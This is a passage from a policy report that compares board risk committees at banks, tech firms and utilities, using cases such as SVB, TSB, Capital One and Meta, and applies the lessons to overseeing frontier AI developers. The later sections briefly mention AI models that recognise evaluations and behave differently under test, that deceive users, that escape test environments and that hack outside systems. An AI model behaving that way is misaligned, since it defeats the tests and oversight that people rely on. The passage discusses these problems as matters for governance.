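*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, 2003 to 2018, and reaches much the same conclusion about required committees. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in its sample with over $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. During the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, these banks had no lower volatility, no smaller loan losses and no better share returns than the other large banks. These results do not support the view, which Congress may have held, that more risk committees would have softened the crisis.

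The researchers then looked at what changed when a bank created a committee. They treated committees created in 2010 or later as a response to the law, and risk did not fall at those banks. The results were mixed for banks that had created committees voluntarily, before 2010. Their tail risk was lower afterward, but their volatility was higher, and their share returns and return on equity were lower.

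Banks with early committees did better when more committee members had relevant experience or training. Bad loans were lower by 0.25 percent of the bank's assets when half the members had this expertise than when none did. That is a large difference, since bad loans averaged only about 0.5 percent of assets at banks with committees in 2006. Banks with more expertise on their early committees also earned higher returns for the risk they took. At banks that created committees after the law passed, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher profits, which looks more like extra risk-taking.

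This pattern suggests that adding an expertise rule may not fix a required committee, because the same qualifications seem to have been more useful at banks that wanted them. But the researchers tested eight outcomes in several ways, so a few of the results, good and bad, could be coincidences. They also could not tell which banks would have created a committee after 2010 without the law.

### How a committee can help without lowering risk

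Banks make money by taking risks, so a good risk committee will not necessarily reduce them. In a 2021 version of their study, Stulz and colleagues offer a theory of how a committee can benefit shareholders even if it doesn't make the bank safer.

In theory, a risk committee is most useful when directors can't judge a bank's risks from its accounts. At a bank that mostly lends to households and small companies, the accounts show most of what directors need to know, such as how many borrowers have stopped paying, and the audit committee can check those numbers. A bank that trades derivatives also needs estimates of losses that have not happened yet, and there are no standard rules for making them. Somebody on the board has to examine how managers produce the estimates and whether traders stay within their limits. This takes time and skill, so it makes sense to give the job to a few directors.

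Once directors trust the estimates, they may decide that the bank has been too timid and let it take more risk. The benefit would then appear as better returns for each unit of risk. A committee can also weaken oversight, because directors who are not on it may stop paying attention to risk. For a simple bank, this harm may outweigh the benefit.

The choices banks made before the law mostly fit this theory. Large, complex banks and those with thinner capital cushions were more likely to have a risk committee. That helps explain why the requirement achieved so little, since many of the banks that most needed a committee already had one. There was also some evidence that other banks lacked a committee for less innocent reasons, as boards were somewhat less likely to have one when the chief executive had been in place longer than most of the directors.

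Frontier AI developers are more like the complex banks. Readers can learn almost nothing from their financial accounts about whether a model might help someone build a weapon, and the available tests are new and disputed. On this theory, a developer without a committee stands to gain more from one than a typical bank did in 2010. The bank studies also include few large, complex companies whose managers would rather not have a committee. But the theory predicts a benefit to shareholders, and a board that trusts safety tests more could also approve bolder releases.

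The researchers also examined whether these committees actively monitor managers or simply approve their proposals. In 2017, one researcher interviewed 19 people who chaired risk committees at US financial companies, 14 of them banks. The interviews averaged more than two hours. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often between meetings and without the chief executive. None wanted to return risk oversight to the audit committee. Stulz and colleagues concluded that the committees were actively monitoring managers.

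The interviews are useful, but the interviewees were describing their own work. When asked how often they disagreed with managers over risk policy, they gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Managers may have dropped bad ideas before the committees saw them, or the committees may have seldom objected to anything.

Georgetown law professor David Wishnick responds to the disappointing results by arguing that the Federal Reserve required the wrong sort of committee. In *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026), he shares Armour and Gordon's concern about shareholders' appetite for risk, and says Congress gave the Federal Reserve a chance to point risk committees in a different direction. But the Federal Reserve did not tell them to put the bank's soundness ahead of profit, tie members' pay to safety, or penalize members who knowingly let managers ignore risk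 limits.

If Wishnick is right, the studies tested committees that still worked for shareholders, and a committee with a public duty might do better. Nobody has tried such a committee on a large scale, so there is no evidence that it would do better. Wishnick accepts that such changes could make directors harder to recruit and managers less open with them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had the risk committee that the law required, and the committee met often. The bank still failed on March 10, 2023, with about $212 billion in assets. Its customers were mostly technology companies, whose deposits mostly exceeded the deposit insurance limit. The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers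 expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10.

Regulation YY applied to SVB's parent company. SVB's *Board Risk Committee Charter* (April 21, 2022) required the committee to approve the company's risk policies and review them at least once a year.

That same month, the chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stopped doing the job. The bank told shareholders that it had kept her on in a non-executive role to smooth the transition, according to Banking Dive. Fortune (2023) reported that she formally left in October and that the bank appointed her successor, Kim Olson, in January 2023. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) gives December 2022 as Olson's start. Either way, the bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months, while interest rates were rising quickly.

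ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports, from the bank's own filing, that SVB's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Regulation YY requires four meetings a year. The committee would have looked excellent by that measure, but the directors may have met more often to make up for the lack of a chief risk officer or because they sensed trouble.

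Bank examiners had formed a very different view. On May 31, 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's banking regulator sent the board a confidential letter about its oversight. The risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other managers present, and it relied heavily on the chief executive to tell it how well the officer was doing. It received limited and inconsistent reports, and the directors had not pressed managers for better ones. The examiners also wrote that the board lacked members with experience managing risk at a large financial institution, although Regulation YY requires at least one such member on the committee.

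The internal auditors had not made up for this. They had left the bank's risk management unit out of their audit plans for both 2020 and 2021, despite signs that it was weak. The risk managers, internal auditors and directors had therefore all fallen short at the same time, and each group could feel reassured because the other two were there.

In its review of the failure, published at the end of April, the Federal Reserve (2023) reported that managers' updates to the board did not properly highlight the bank's shortage of ready cash until November 2022. Since July, the bank had been failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Managers switched to milder assumptions in those tests, which hid some of the danger.

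The directors' risk limits did not work much better. The bank had broken its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing their model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the measured risk, but the bank still held the same bonds. Over the same period, it removed hedges (investments that would have gained value as rates rose). The thresholds proposed for AI developers could fail in the same way if the people who must stay within them can also change the tests.

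The directors knew about at least some of the problems. Wishnick notes that the risk committee tolerated breaches of important limits and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve found that the board often treated examiners' findings as a compliance exercise, and that senior managers' pay depended on short-term profits and was not tied to any measure of risk. One director told examiners that controls always lag growth.

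Examiners share the blame. The bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve had also loosened its rules for banks of this size in 2019. The Fed's review has limits, since staff wrote it in under seven weeks and with hindsight.

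Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which also collapsed in 2023, had separate risk committees too, although Regulation YY did not apply to them because neither had a parent holding company. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) summarizes an article by Richard Cassin, who found this alarming and suspected that other directors defer to such committees. These failures prove little about whether committees help, because Stulz and colleagues found that over 90 percent of large US banks had one from 2014 on, so a large bank that fails will nearly always have one. They do show that having a committee is not enough to keep a bank safe. Credit Suisse shows this too. According to Wishnick, its US risk committee allowed the bank to lose $5.5 billion by lending to one rich investor's firm.

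### Do bank directors have too much to do?

Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *Board to Death* (2018) that directors of large banks are too busy to do the job properly, which is another reason bank boards might miss warnings. Rules written after the crisis gave directors far more to read and approve, and many also held executive jobs elsewhere or sat on several other boards. A risk committee of such directors may meet every requirement and still not have time to understand what it approves.

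The interviews with committee chairs give this some support. The chairs said that regulatory matters, such as preparing for an inspection or responding to the last one, took up about 54 percent of their meetings on average. Stulz and colleagues think this limits how much monitoring the committees can do. It is less clear that it left too little time for new dangers. The researchers used two AI models to assess, from the 14 bank transcripts, whether each committee left enough time for emerging issues. Where the models found an answer, one classified 38 percent of the committees as leaving enough time and the other classified 75 percent that way.

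The usual reply is that much of this regulatory work is risk management. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners' unresolved findings covered liquidity and interest rate risk, the two weaknesses that caused the bank to fail. The board might have saved the bank by spending more of its time on those findings. Setting up a committee is also one way to relieve an overloaded board.

Kress wanted to limit directors' outside commitments rather than reduce their responsibilities, and Wishnick cites Kress as arguing that the risk committee requirement itself should address the problem. The EU already limits non-executive directors of significant banks to four boards in most cases, but Regulation YY has no equivalent. A limit is easy to check and costs little, but it would make qualified directors even harder to find in a field as small as AI safety.

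### What bank data cannot reveal about catastrophes

All of these studies rely on things that happen to banks all the time, such as daily share price movements and borrowers who stop paying each year. These events give researchers plenty of data, but they differ from a collapse that harms the public. Even tail risk describes a bank's dozen worst days in an ordinary year.

Share prices also reflect potential losses only if shareholders know about them and would bear them. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $16 billion, which the bank's share price never reflected because shareholders did not have to pay it. A committee that mainly protected people other than shareholders could therefore do a lot of good without making the share price less volatile.

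Rare events are hard to study even with the right measure. The 14 banks that had to add a committee provide at most about 70 years of data after the law passed, counting five years for each bank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each bank had a 1 percent chance of collapsing in any year and that a committee would halve that chance. Researchers should then expect 0.7 collapses without the committees and 0.35 with them. The most likely number is zero in both cases, so a committee that halved the risk would probably appear to have no effect.

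Balasubramanyan and colleagues also left out banks that failed or that another company took over. This is a reasonable way to get a consistent set of share prices, but it removes the cases that matter most for judging whether committees prevent disasters. Even if they are right that committees did not reduce volatility, committees might still prevent collapses. That possibility is not evidence for a requirement, though, because nobody has shown that a committee prevented a collapse.

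AI developers have no measure like a bank's loan losses for their most serious risks. A developer's share price, if it has one, will mostly follow sales and investors' enthusiasm for the technology. To test whether a committee requirement made developers safer, researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as models getting out of test environments or managers releasing a model before the safety team had finished its checks. The counting would have to start before the law took effect and use the same method at every company.

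## Can directors oversee technology risk?

An AI developer's risk committee would do work closer to overseeing a bank's computer systems than overseeing its loans. TSB in Britain and Capital One in the United States had board risk committees but still suffered serious technology failures. At each bank, directors could have asked better questions without being engineers. But nobody told TSB's directors about the decision that mattered most, and Capital One's internal auditors missed many of the bank's weaknesses. Studies of whether committees and expert directors prevent such failures give mixed results, partly because companies that look harder for security breaches find more of them.

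### TSB's move to a new system

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted it to use a new version of Sabadell's own system, which the Sabadell subsidiary SABIS would build and run. TSB moved most of its operations over one weekend in April 2018, with essentially no way to go back. The customer records transferred correctly, but up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The failure cost TSB £330 million.

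TSB had extensive oversight on paper. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the British bank supervisor fined TSB, describes three lines of defense, more than 40 consultants' reports, and independent advisers who helped directors ask executives the right questions. The board's audit committee was the main forum for overseeing the project. The risk committee had the narrower job of overseeing how the project might affect the bank's everyday business.

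TSB planned to move in November 2017. That September, executives told the board they would miss the date. Nine days later, before anyone had finished a new plan, TSB publicly announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. Outside consultants had just projected that, at its current pace, TSB would need until May to pass every user test, or until the end of February if it ran fewer of them. The plan executives brought to the board in October assumed nearly all of this testing would be over by the end of December.

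TSB's board approved the plan, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that directors had not challenged it enough. The law firm Slaughter and May, which the board hired to investigate, concluded that the directors had asked some pertinent questions but missed several "common sense" ones, BBC News reported. For example, they did not ask why TSB expected to be ready only four months late when parts of the project were as much as seven months behind, a question that a director could ask without understanding software.

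The October plan also contained three safeguards. TSB would run fewer kinds of tests at the same time, complete a clean trial of the data transfer before starting dress rehearsals, and repeat earlier tests at the end to check that later changes had not broken anything. By April, TSB had departed from all three. Executives told the board about this on April 10, and the directors asked for an overall assessment of whether the testing was adequate. The executives promised it for April 18, the day the board was due to vote. The recommendation to proceed came in a 972-page memo.

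The directors did not know about a more serious departure from the testing plan. The new system ran on two data centers that shared the work, and TSB had planned to test them together under a heavy load. SABIS proposed testing only one, because a full test would have shut down cash machines and other live services for three or four hours. TSB's technology staff agreed because they assumed that the two centers had the same settings, and that a system that coped at half capacity would easily cope at full capacity. But some of the settings were wrong. After the launch, the system sometimes sent customers who had logged in through one center to the other, which had no record of their session.

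The technology staff saw testing only one center as a purely technical choice, so they did not record it or report it to the committees above them. The final test report mentioned the single center, but only as a reason to expect better performance after the launch. The two-page summary that executives relied on did not point it out. TSB's risk managers might have noticed, but about two weeks before the launch, executives asked them to wind up their oversight so that it would not distract staff. The risk managers still supported going ahead, but noted that their review of some of the testing had been limited. The Prudential Regulation Authority found no sign that the board discussed this limitation.

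TSB's board rejected parts of Slaughter and May's report. TSB (2019) pointed to nine successful rehearsals and early launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. It added that outside experts had reviewed the project's governance and found it rigorous. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*, Slaughter and May objected that the board had taken no independent advice on the project as a whole. Both accounts may be right, since TSB paid many advisers to review parts of the project but apparently none to judge whether the bank was ready.

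Slaughter and May's investigators also disagreed with TSB about how many faults the system had. Tech Monitor reports that they counted 4,424 open defects at the launch, while TSB maintained that only 98 were relevant to the move. The investigators had months to study the database and still could not agree with the bank, whereas directors deciding whether to launch had to rely on whatever figure executives gave them.

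A better committee could probably have delayed the move. Slaughter and May expected that the board would have acted differently had it understood how much of the software was new and how little SABIS's experience resembled the job, according to ITPro's *TSB's IT disaster pinned on 'big bang' approach to migration* (2019). A committee member who had run a large technology project might well have seen both problems. But a delay would have helped only if TSB had used it to test the two centers together, and the people in charge of testing did not think that necessary. The committee would have had a better chance of learning that the centers had not been tested together if it had required a written list of every planned test that staff dropped or changed.

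The committee could also have agreed on the conditions for launching in advance. After the launch, TSB called in IBM, which told the board in a very early assessment that it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live (IBM, 2018). Without such criteria, directors had to decide in April how many faults to accept, under pressure from a public deadline.

The regulator did not prevent the failure either. Less than three weeks before the launch, it asked whether TSB would stop if many problems remained, and it later expressed concern that the bank might not have time for adequate testing. TSB's board considered these concerns and went ahead. Britain's two financial regulators fined the bank a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not properly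 considered whether to investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready. Personal penalties like this give executives a reason to check what they tell directors, which a committee rule alone does not.

### Capital One's unfinished repairs

Capital One moved much of its computing to rented cloud servers after 2015. In March 2019 an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall and copied the personal information of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank found out in July, when an outside security researcher reported the weakness. In a letter to Capital One, the Office of Senator Warren (2019) complained that the bank's internal controls and audits appeared never to have detected the breach.

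Regulation YY required Capital One, as the parent of large national banks, to have a risk committee. But the *Consent Order* (2020) from the OCC, which supervises those banks, is mainly about the auditors and the board. The OCC found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud. Internal auditors then missed numerous weaknesses and did not effectively report the ones they found to the audit committee. The board "failed to take effective actions to hold management accountable" on some concerns the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings, and the OCC (2020) fined it $80 million.

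The directors therefore knew about some problems and did not make managers fix them. They needed to keep asking when managers would finish each repair and why it was late, which takes persistence more than technical knowledge. The OCC ordered the bank to require these explanations from managers and to give the board clearer reports on how serious each problem was and what managers had done about it.

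Capital One's board had technical knowledge. In 2016 it recruited Tom Killalea, who had been Amazon's chief information security officer, as American Banker's *Capital One adds former Amazon exec to its board* reports. In its 2019 filing for shareholders, Capital One listed cyber risk among the subjects on which it wanted directors who could challenge managers. Killalea may have helped prevent other breaches, and he arrived after the bank had started moving to the cloud, so one breach does not prove that he made no difference. But a part-time director depends on auditors to find bad firewall settings.

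A more insistent committee could probably have gotten the known weaknesses fixed sooner. It is less clear whether this would have stopped the intruder, because the OCC did not say whether those weaknesses included the flawed firewall. If the auditors missed that flaw, the directors could not have followed up on it.

As part of its remedy, the OCC required the board to appoint another committee of at least three people, most of them directors from outside management, to meet at least quarterly and monitor the repairs. Unlike an ordinary risk committee, this one had a specific list of work to check, and the board had to send its progress reports to bank examiners. The bank also had to give examiners a risk assessment before making any material change to its technology. The OCC has since lifted the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019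 data breach*. It was presumably satisfied with the repairs, but the examiners may have contributed as much to them as the committee did.

### Do technology committees prevent breaches?

A few boards have a committee just for technology. In *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018) studied breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. They found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. New committees accounted for most of this difference. As committees became more established, their companies became less likely to report a breach.

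Setting up a committee is unlikely to attract hackers. A company may set one up because it has just suffered a breach or knows that its security is poor. This selection problem also affects studies of banks. Or the committee may lead the company to look harder for breaches and be more open about them.

An invented example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose a company suffers ten breaches a year and notices three. Its board sets up a technology committee, which persuades managers to pay for better monitoring. The next year the company suffers eight breaches and notices six. It is now safer, but the number of breaches it reports has doubled. A researcher who sees only the reports would conclude that the committee made the company less safe.

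The pattern that Higgs and colleagues found over time fits this explanation, since better monitoring would reveal many old problems at first and fewer once the company had fixed them. But the same pattern would appear if companies set up committees after an unusually bad year and would have returned to normal without them. Higgs and colleagues also found that share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee. Investors may have trusted such companies to recover, which does not show that the companies were more secure.

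*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (2021), by Shinichi Kamiya, Jun-Koo Kang and colleagues, reports a more encouraging pattern in successful attacks on American companies between 2005 and 2017. Companies whose boards had paid less attention to risk management were more likely to suffer one, as were large, well-known and highly valued companies. Attacks that exposed customers' financial information cost shareholders far more than the direct expenses of dealing with them. Afterward, boards paid more attention to risk and cut chief executives' bonuses.

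This last result makes the others harder to interpret. If attacks make boards pay more attention to risk, many companies with attentive boards will be ones that hackers have already breached. Kamiya and colleagues reduced the problem by looking at boards as they were before the attacks. But the attentive boards may simply have belonged to more careful companies.

Newer research on US public companies from 2010 to 2021 examines what directors know rather than which committees they have. Companies whose boards knew more about information technology had fewer breaches that began with human error, such as phishing and badly configured systems, and lost fewer records when breaches occurred. Companies that added such directors after an attack had fewer breaches later. To separate the directors' effect from other differences between companies, the research used variation among states in the supply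 of qualified directors after the states passed laws requiring companies to disclose breaches. But the laws may also have pushed companies to improve their security directly, which could make the directors look more useful than they were.

This research gives some support for having directors who understand technology, and less for having a technology committee. It also suggests how to judge a committee at an AI developer. In its first year or two, a good committee should probably lead the company to report more incidents, such as models getting out of test environments. A regulator or newspaper that treated the increase as proof of failure would encourage the next committee not to look for incidents. Better measures would be how long incidents went unnoticed and how often outsiders found them first, because more thorough monitoring should improve both.

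### What outsiders can learn

A rule requiring independent directors assumes that outsiders can learn enough about a company to oversee it. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas tested this assumption in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). They compared companies that had to add outside directors under the rules adopted after the Enron scandal with companies that already complied.

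On average, the added outsiders made little difference to performance, but performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand and worsened at those they could not. The researchers considered a company hard to understand if few stock analysts covered it, or if the analysts' profit forecasts disagreed with each other and turned out wrong.

This study is probably the best evidence against assuming that an independent committee at an AI developer must be useful. The risks of a new model are much harder for an outsider to judge than a retailer's profits. But the study measured profits and market value, not safety, so it cannot show that outsiders would make a developer more dangerous. It also covered outsiders who helped run the whole company, whereas a committee that only asks questions about safety would have fewer chances to make bad business decisions.

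A law could also make it easier for directors to get information by giving them their own technical staff, direct access to engineers, and reports from outside auditors. The reasoning of Duchin and colleagues suggests that these powers would matter more at an AI developer than at an ordinary company, and that requiring directors to be independent without them could hurt the company's performance.

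Choosing directors who already understand the business would also lower the cost, but might not make the company more cautious. A study by Minton, Taillard and Williamson linked financial experts on US bank boards to more risk-taking. Its evidence did not support the explanation that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything. Banks with more experts had performed slightly better before the crisis, so the extra risk may have looked worthwhile at the time.

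An expert in AI might likewise favor releasing a model despite a worrying test result, because the benefits look large or a competitor is about to release something similar.

Most boards still have little expertise in AI. For *Governance of AI* (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries. Two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79 percent in its previous survey. Almost a third said AI was not on the board's agenda.

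Company filings are more encouraging. EY (2024), another large consulting firm, found that 71 percent of Fortune 100 companies mentioned cybersecurity in at least one director's biography, up from 34 percent in 2018, even though the SEC had dropped its plan to make companies disclose such expertise. In 2025, EY found that 44 percent of the companies it reviewed mentioned AI among directors' qualifications, up from 26 percent a year earlier. These counts reflect what companies want investors to see, and a company could list AI among a director's qualifications because the director once oversaw the purchase of an AI product.

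Both firms sell advice to boards, so they have some interest in finding that boards need help. Most of the companies they examined use AI rather than develop it. Directors of a frontier developer hear about models constantly and probably know much more about AI than those companies' directors. But they may know what a model can do for customers without knowing whether a safety test is reliable, and neither firm asked about safety tests.

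### Where AI is harder than banking technology

TSB tested its system under conditions that differed from real use, and nobody told the directors that this mattered. AI developers have a similar problem that is harder to fix, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models about 1,000 records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, to see how well they could tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better than chance, though not as well as people did. TSB could have solved its problem by shutting down some services for a few hours, but an AI developer cannot be sure of making a test look like real use. Its directors should therefore treat a good test result as weaker evidence than a bank's directors would.

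Capital One's directors could at least have insisted on repairs that security engineers knew how to make. Engineers also know how to fix some faults in AI systems, such as a test environment with an open connection to the internet, but not others. If a model sometimes deceives its users, engineers may disagree about the cause and about whether further training has removed the behavior or only made it harder to detect. Managers may then tell the committee in good faith that they have fixed the problem when they have not.

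Specialists also disagree about what counts as safe. TSB and its investigators disagreed about how many defects mattered, although they were looking at the same database. In AI, one researcher may see a high score on a test of hacking skill as a reason to stop, while another thinks the test measures the wrong thing. Directors cannot settle such an argument themselves, but they can make sure they hear it by speaking to the researchers who disagree with a recommendation as well as to the manager who makes it.

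Speed is another difficulty. TSB's staff dropped the test of both data centers at some point in the seven weeks before the launch, so a committee that met once a quarter could easily have missed the whole episode. TSB had also spent more than two years preparing for a single launch. If an AI developer updates its models almost weekly, as Ball observes, it will make about a dozen changes between quarterly meetings. More frequent meetings would help a little, but part-time directors cannot review every update. They would have to decide in advance which changes and test results they must see at once, and who can halt work in the meantime.

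Some of the two banks' failures take no technical knowledge to spot, so directors of an AI developer could watch for them from the first meeting. TSB's executives let a public deadline shape the testing, and OpenAI's executives reportedly pressed for faster testing before its models began hacking outside systems. Directors can ask who set a release date and what staff had to leave out to meet it. TSB's managers also suspended the risk team's work just before the launch, which directors can refuse to allow.

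The committee would need technical help to judge the tests themselves. OpenAI's safety committee has included technical experts, but few people are qualified, and many of them work for a competitor or own shares in one. If they left the industry to avoid such conflicts, their knowledge may be out of date within a year or so. Hiring advisers who are not directors would widen the choice, since an adviser can work on one release and then leave. TSB's experience suggests that at least one adviser should be responsible for telling the committee in writing whether the whole system is ready.

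## Safety and privacy committees imposed on other companies

Outside banking, four well-known board committees were created or took their present form because of a scandal, a disaster or a lawsuit. Facebook has one for privacy, California's electric utilities for wildfires, Boeing for aircraft safety and Alphabet for legal compliance. Nobody has shown that any of them prevented an accident, and Boeing and the utilities had serious accidents afterward. Facebook's committee has the strongest protection from the company's managers and controlling shareholder. It also works with an outside assessor whose reports go to the regulator.

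### Facebook's privacy committee

In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook not to mislead users about privacy. It later accused the company of violating that order within months, and of deceptions that contributed to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of users. Facebook settled in July 2019 without admitting the allegations, agreeing to pay $5 billion and follow new rules for 20 years. The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019) sets out the rules. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

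The order requires a privacy committee made up entirely of independent directors. Each must be able to understand compliance programs and privacy policies. This standard is lower than the one Regulation YY sets for the one expert on a bank's risk committee, but it applies to every member. The committee must meet at least four times a year. Managers brief it each quarter on the state of the privacy program, whether the company is complying with the order, and serious risks, including old ones that persist.

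Facebook also needs the approval of a majority of the committee to appoint or remove the outside assessor who examines the privacy program, and the FTC must approve the choice too. The company needs the same majority to remove the employees in charge of the program. Regulation YY does not give chief risk officers at large American banks this protection.

Most of the committee's independent information comes from the assessor. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before releasing it, and write a fuller report on the riskier ones. The assessor receives those reports, with a list of all the decisions, at least three weeks before each quarterly meeting, and spends part of the meeting with the directors without managers present. Every two years the assessor completes a full assessment, which may not rely mainly on what managers say. Facebook must send it to the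 FTC within ten days, so the directors cannot withhold a bad report from the agency.

FTC (2019) stressed that Facebook's controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg, could not remove privacy committee members for doing their job in good faith. Because he had a majority of the votes but less than two-thirds, the order made Facebook change its corporate charter so that removing a member for good-faith committee work, or on a pretext, takes two-thirds of the voting power. A nominating committee of independent directors must also recommend anyone who joins or leaves the privacy committee. However, Meta's directors stand for election every year, and the order does not oblige a controlling shareholder to vote for them again.

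The order does not let the committee stop a product. Its members still owe their legal duties as directors to the company and its shareholders, not to the users whose data is at risk. Zuckerberg, as chief executive, must personally certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, although he may rely on certifications from his staff.

The assessor's first report, in mid-2021, covered the program's first six months. Two years later, FTC (2023) alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the order, citing several gaps and weaknesses the assessor had found. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023), the FTC's staff thought these faults were numerous and serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public, but heavy redactions hide what they were. A group of advocacy organizations, in EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order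 to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, quoted the assessor's view that fixing the faults would take "substantial additional work".

The FTC's two further allegations are weak evidence about the committee. Some children using the Messenger Kids app could talk to people their parents had not approved, but Meta fixed that in 2019, before the committee existed. App developers also kept access to some data that Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off. Meta says it found and fixed that error in June 2020, less than two months after the order took effect.

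Meta (2024) replied that the FTC was judging a 20-year program by its first six months. The assessor had called the program "appropriately comprehensive" and had since confirmed that Meta had dealt with the early faults. Meta argued that most of these faults concerned safeguards that went beyond what the order required. Meta also said it had spent billions of dollars on the program and hired hundreds of people. In an expert report that Meta submitted, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School wrote that the number of gaps in a compliance program is not a useful sign of how well it works.

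Soltes has a point, since a company with better monitoring also reports more security breaches. A count of faults means little unless the reader knows how serious they were. Meta's public reply has many redactions too, so although the FTC can read the full assessments, the public cannot tell from the redacted documents whether the program was good.

Meta also noted that the FTC had not faulted its board or its privacy committee in its findings. The committee may have done its job well, or the FTC may have concentrated on the program and not looked closely at the directors. The order introduced the committee, the assessor, the product reviews and the chief executive's certification together, so any improvement in Meta's handling of data could have come from any of them. The assessor did find problems, but an assessor reporting directly to the FTC might have found them without a committee.

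In 2023 the FTC proposed going much further, by barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed that the privacy program had no material gaps. One member of the privacy committee would also have to come from a nonprofit that works on privacy or civil liberties, or have worked at one in the previous five years. Meta objected that the freeze on releases would turn the assessor into a manager, and that punishing the company for gaps would discourage people from reporting them. The second objection is serious, because an AI developer whose releases stopped whenever an auditor found a fault would have good reason to hire a lenient auditor.

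The proposal has been in litigation ever since. In May 2025 an appeals court let Meta pursue its challenge (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). The following April the government asked a judge to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). In November 2026 Meta was still arguing that only the court had power over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). A committee that rests on a settlement can therefore be very hard to strengthen later, whereas Congress could amend a statute without the company's consent.

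In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. At least some of the false statements followed the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, so they may well predate the committee.

The order may already apply to some of Meta's AI products. In October 2025 Meta disclosed that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and advertisements they see. The Center for Digital Democracy (2025) argued that the order obliges Meta to assess the privacy risks of this practice under FTC oversight. But the committee deals with personal data, so its work would not cover a model that helped someone attack a power grid unless user data was also involved.

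### Wildfire safety at California's utilities

California used money to get companies to form the committees it wanted. In November 2018, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company filed for bankruptcy two months later. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) moved quickly and became law on July 12, 2019. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1054 Analysis* (2019) was for a hearing on July 8 and covered a version amended on July 5.

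The law set up a Wildfire Fund of about $21 billion, paid for by utilities' shareholders and customers, to cover claims from fires that power equipment starts. After the fund pays, regulators decide whether the utility acted reasonably. If it did not, it must repay the fund, up to a limit. Nossaman's *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund and Overhauls California's Approach* explains that the limit does not apply if the utility lacked a valid safety certificate or consciously disregarded other people's safety. Regulators also presume that a utility with a certificate acted reasonably, unless somebody raises serious doubt about its conduct.

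To get a certificate, a utility must have a board safety committee whose members have "relevant safety experience", according to the statute on FindLaw. *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*, from Energy Safety, the state office that issues the certificates, lists this as one of seven conditions. Others include an approved wildfire prevention plan, executive pay that the office approves, and safety reports from the board to regulators.

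The experience rule is broader than the American bank rule, because it appears to cover every member of the committee. But the law does not define "relevant", require the members to be independent, or give the committee any powers. It does, however, require the utility to tell regulators each quarter what the safety committee recommended and what the company did about its earlier recommendations. Regulators can therefore see whether managers are ignoring the directors, which bank examiners would have to work out from the minutes.

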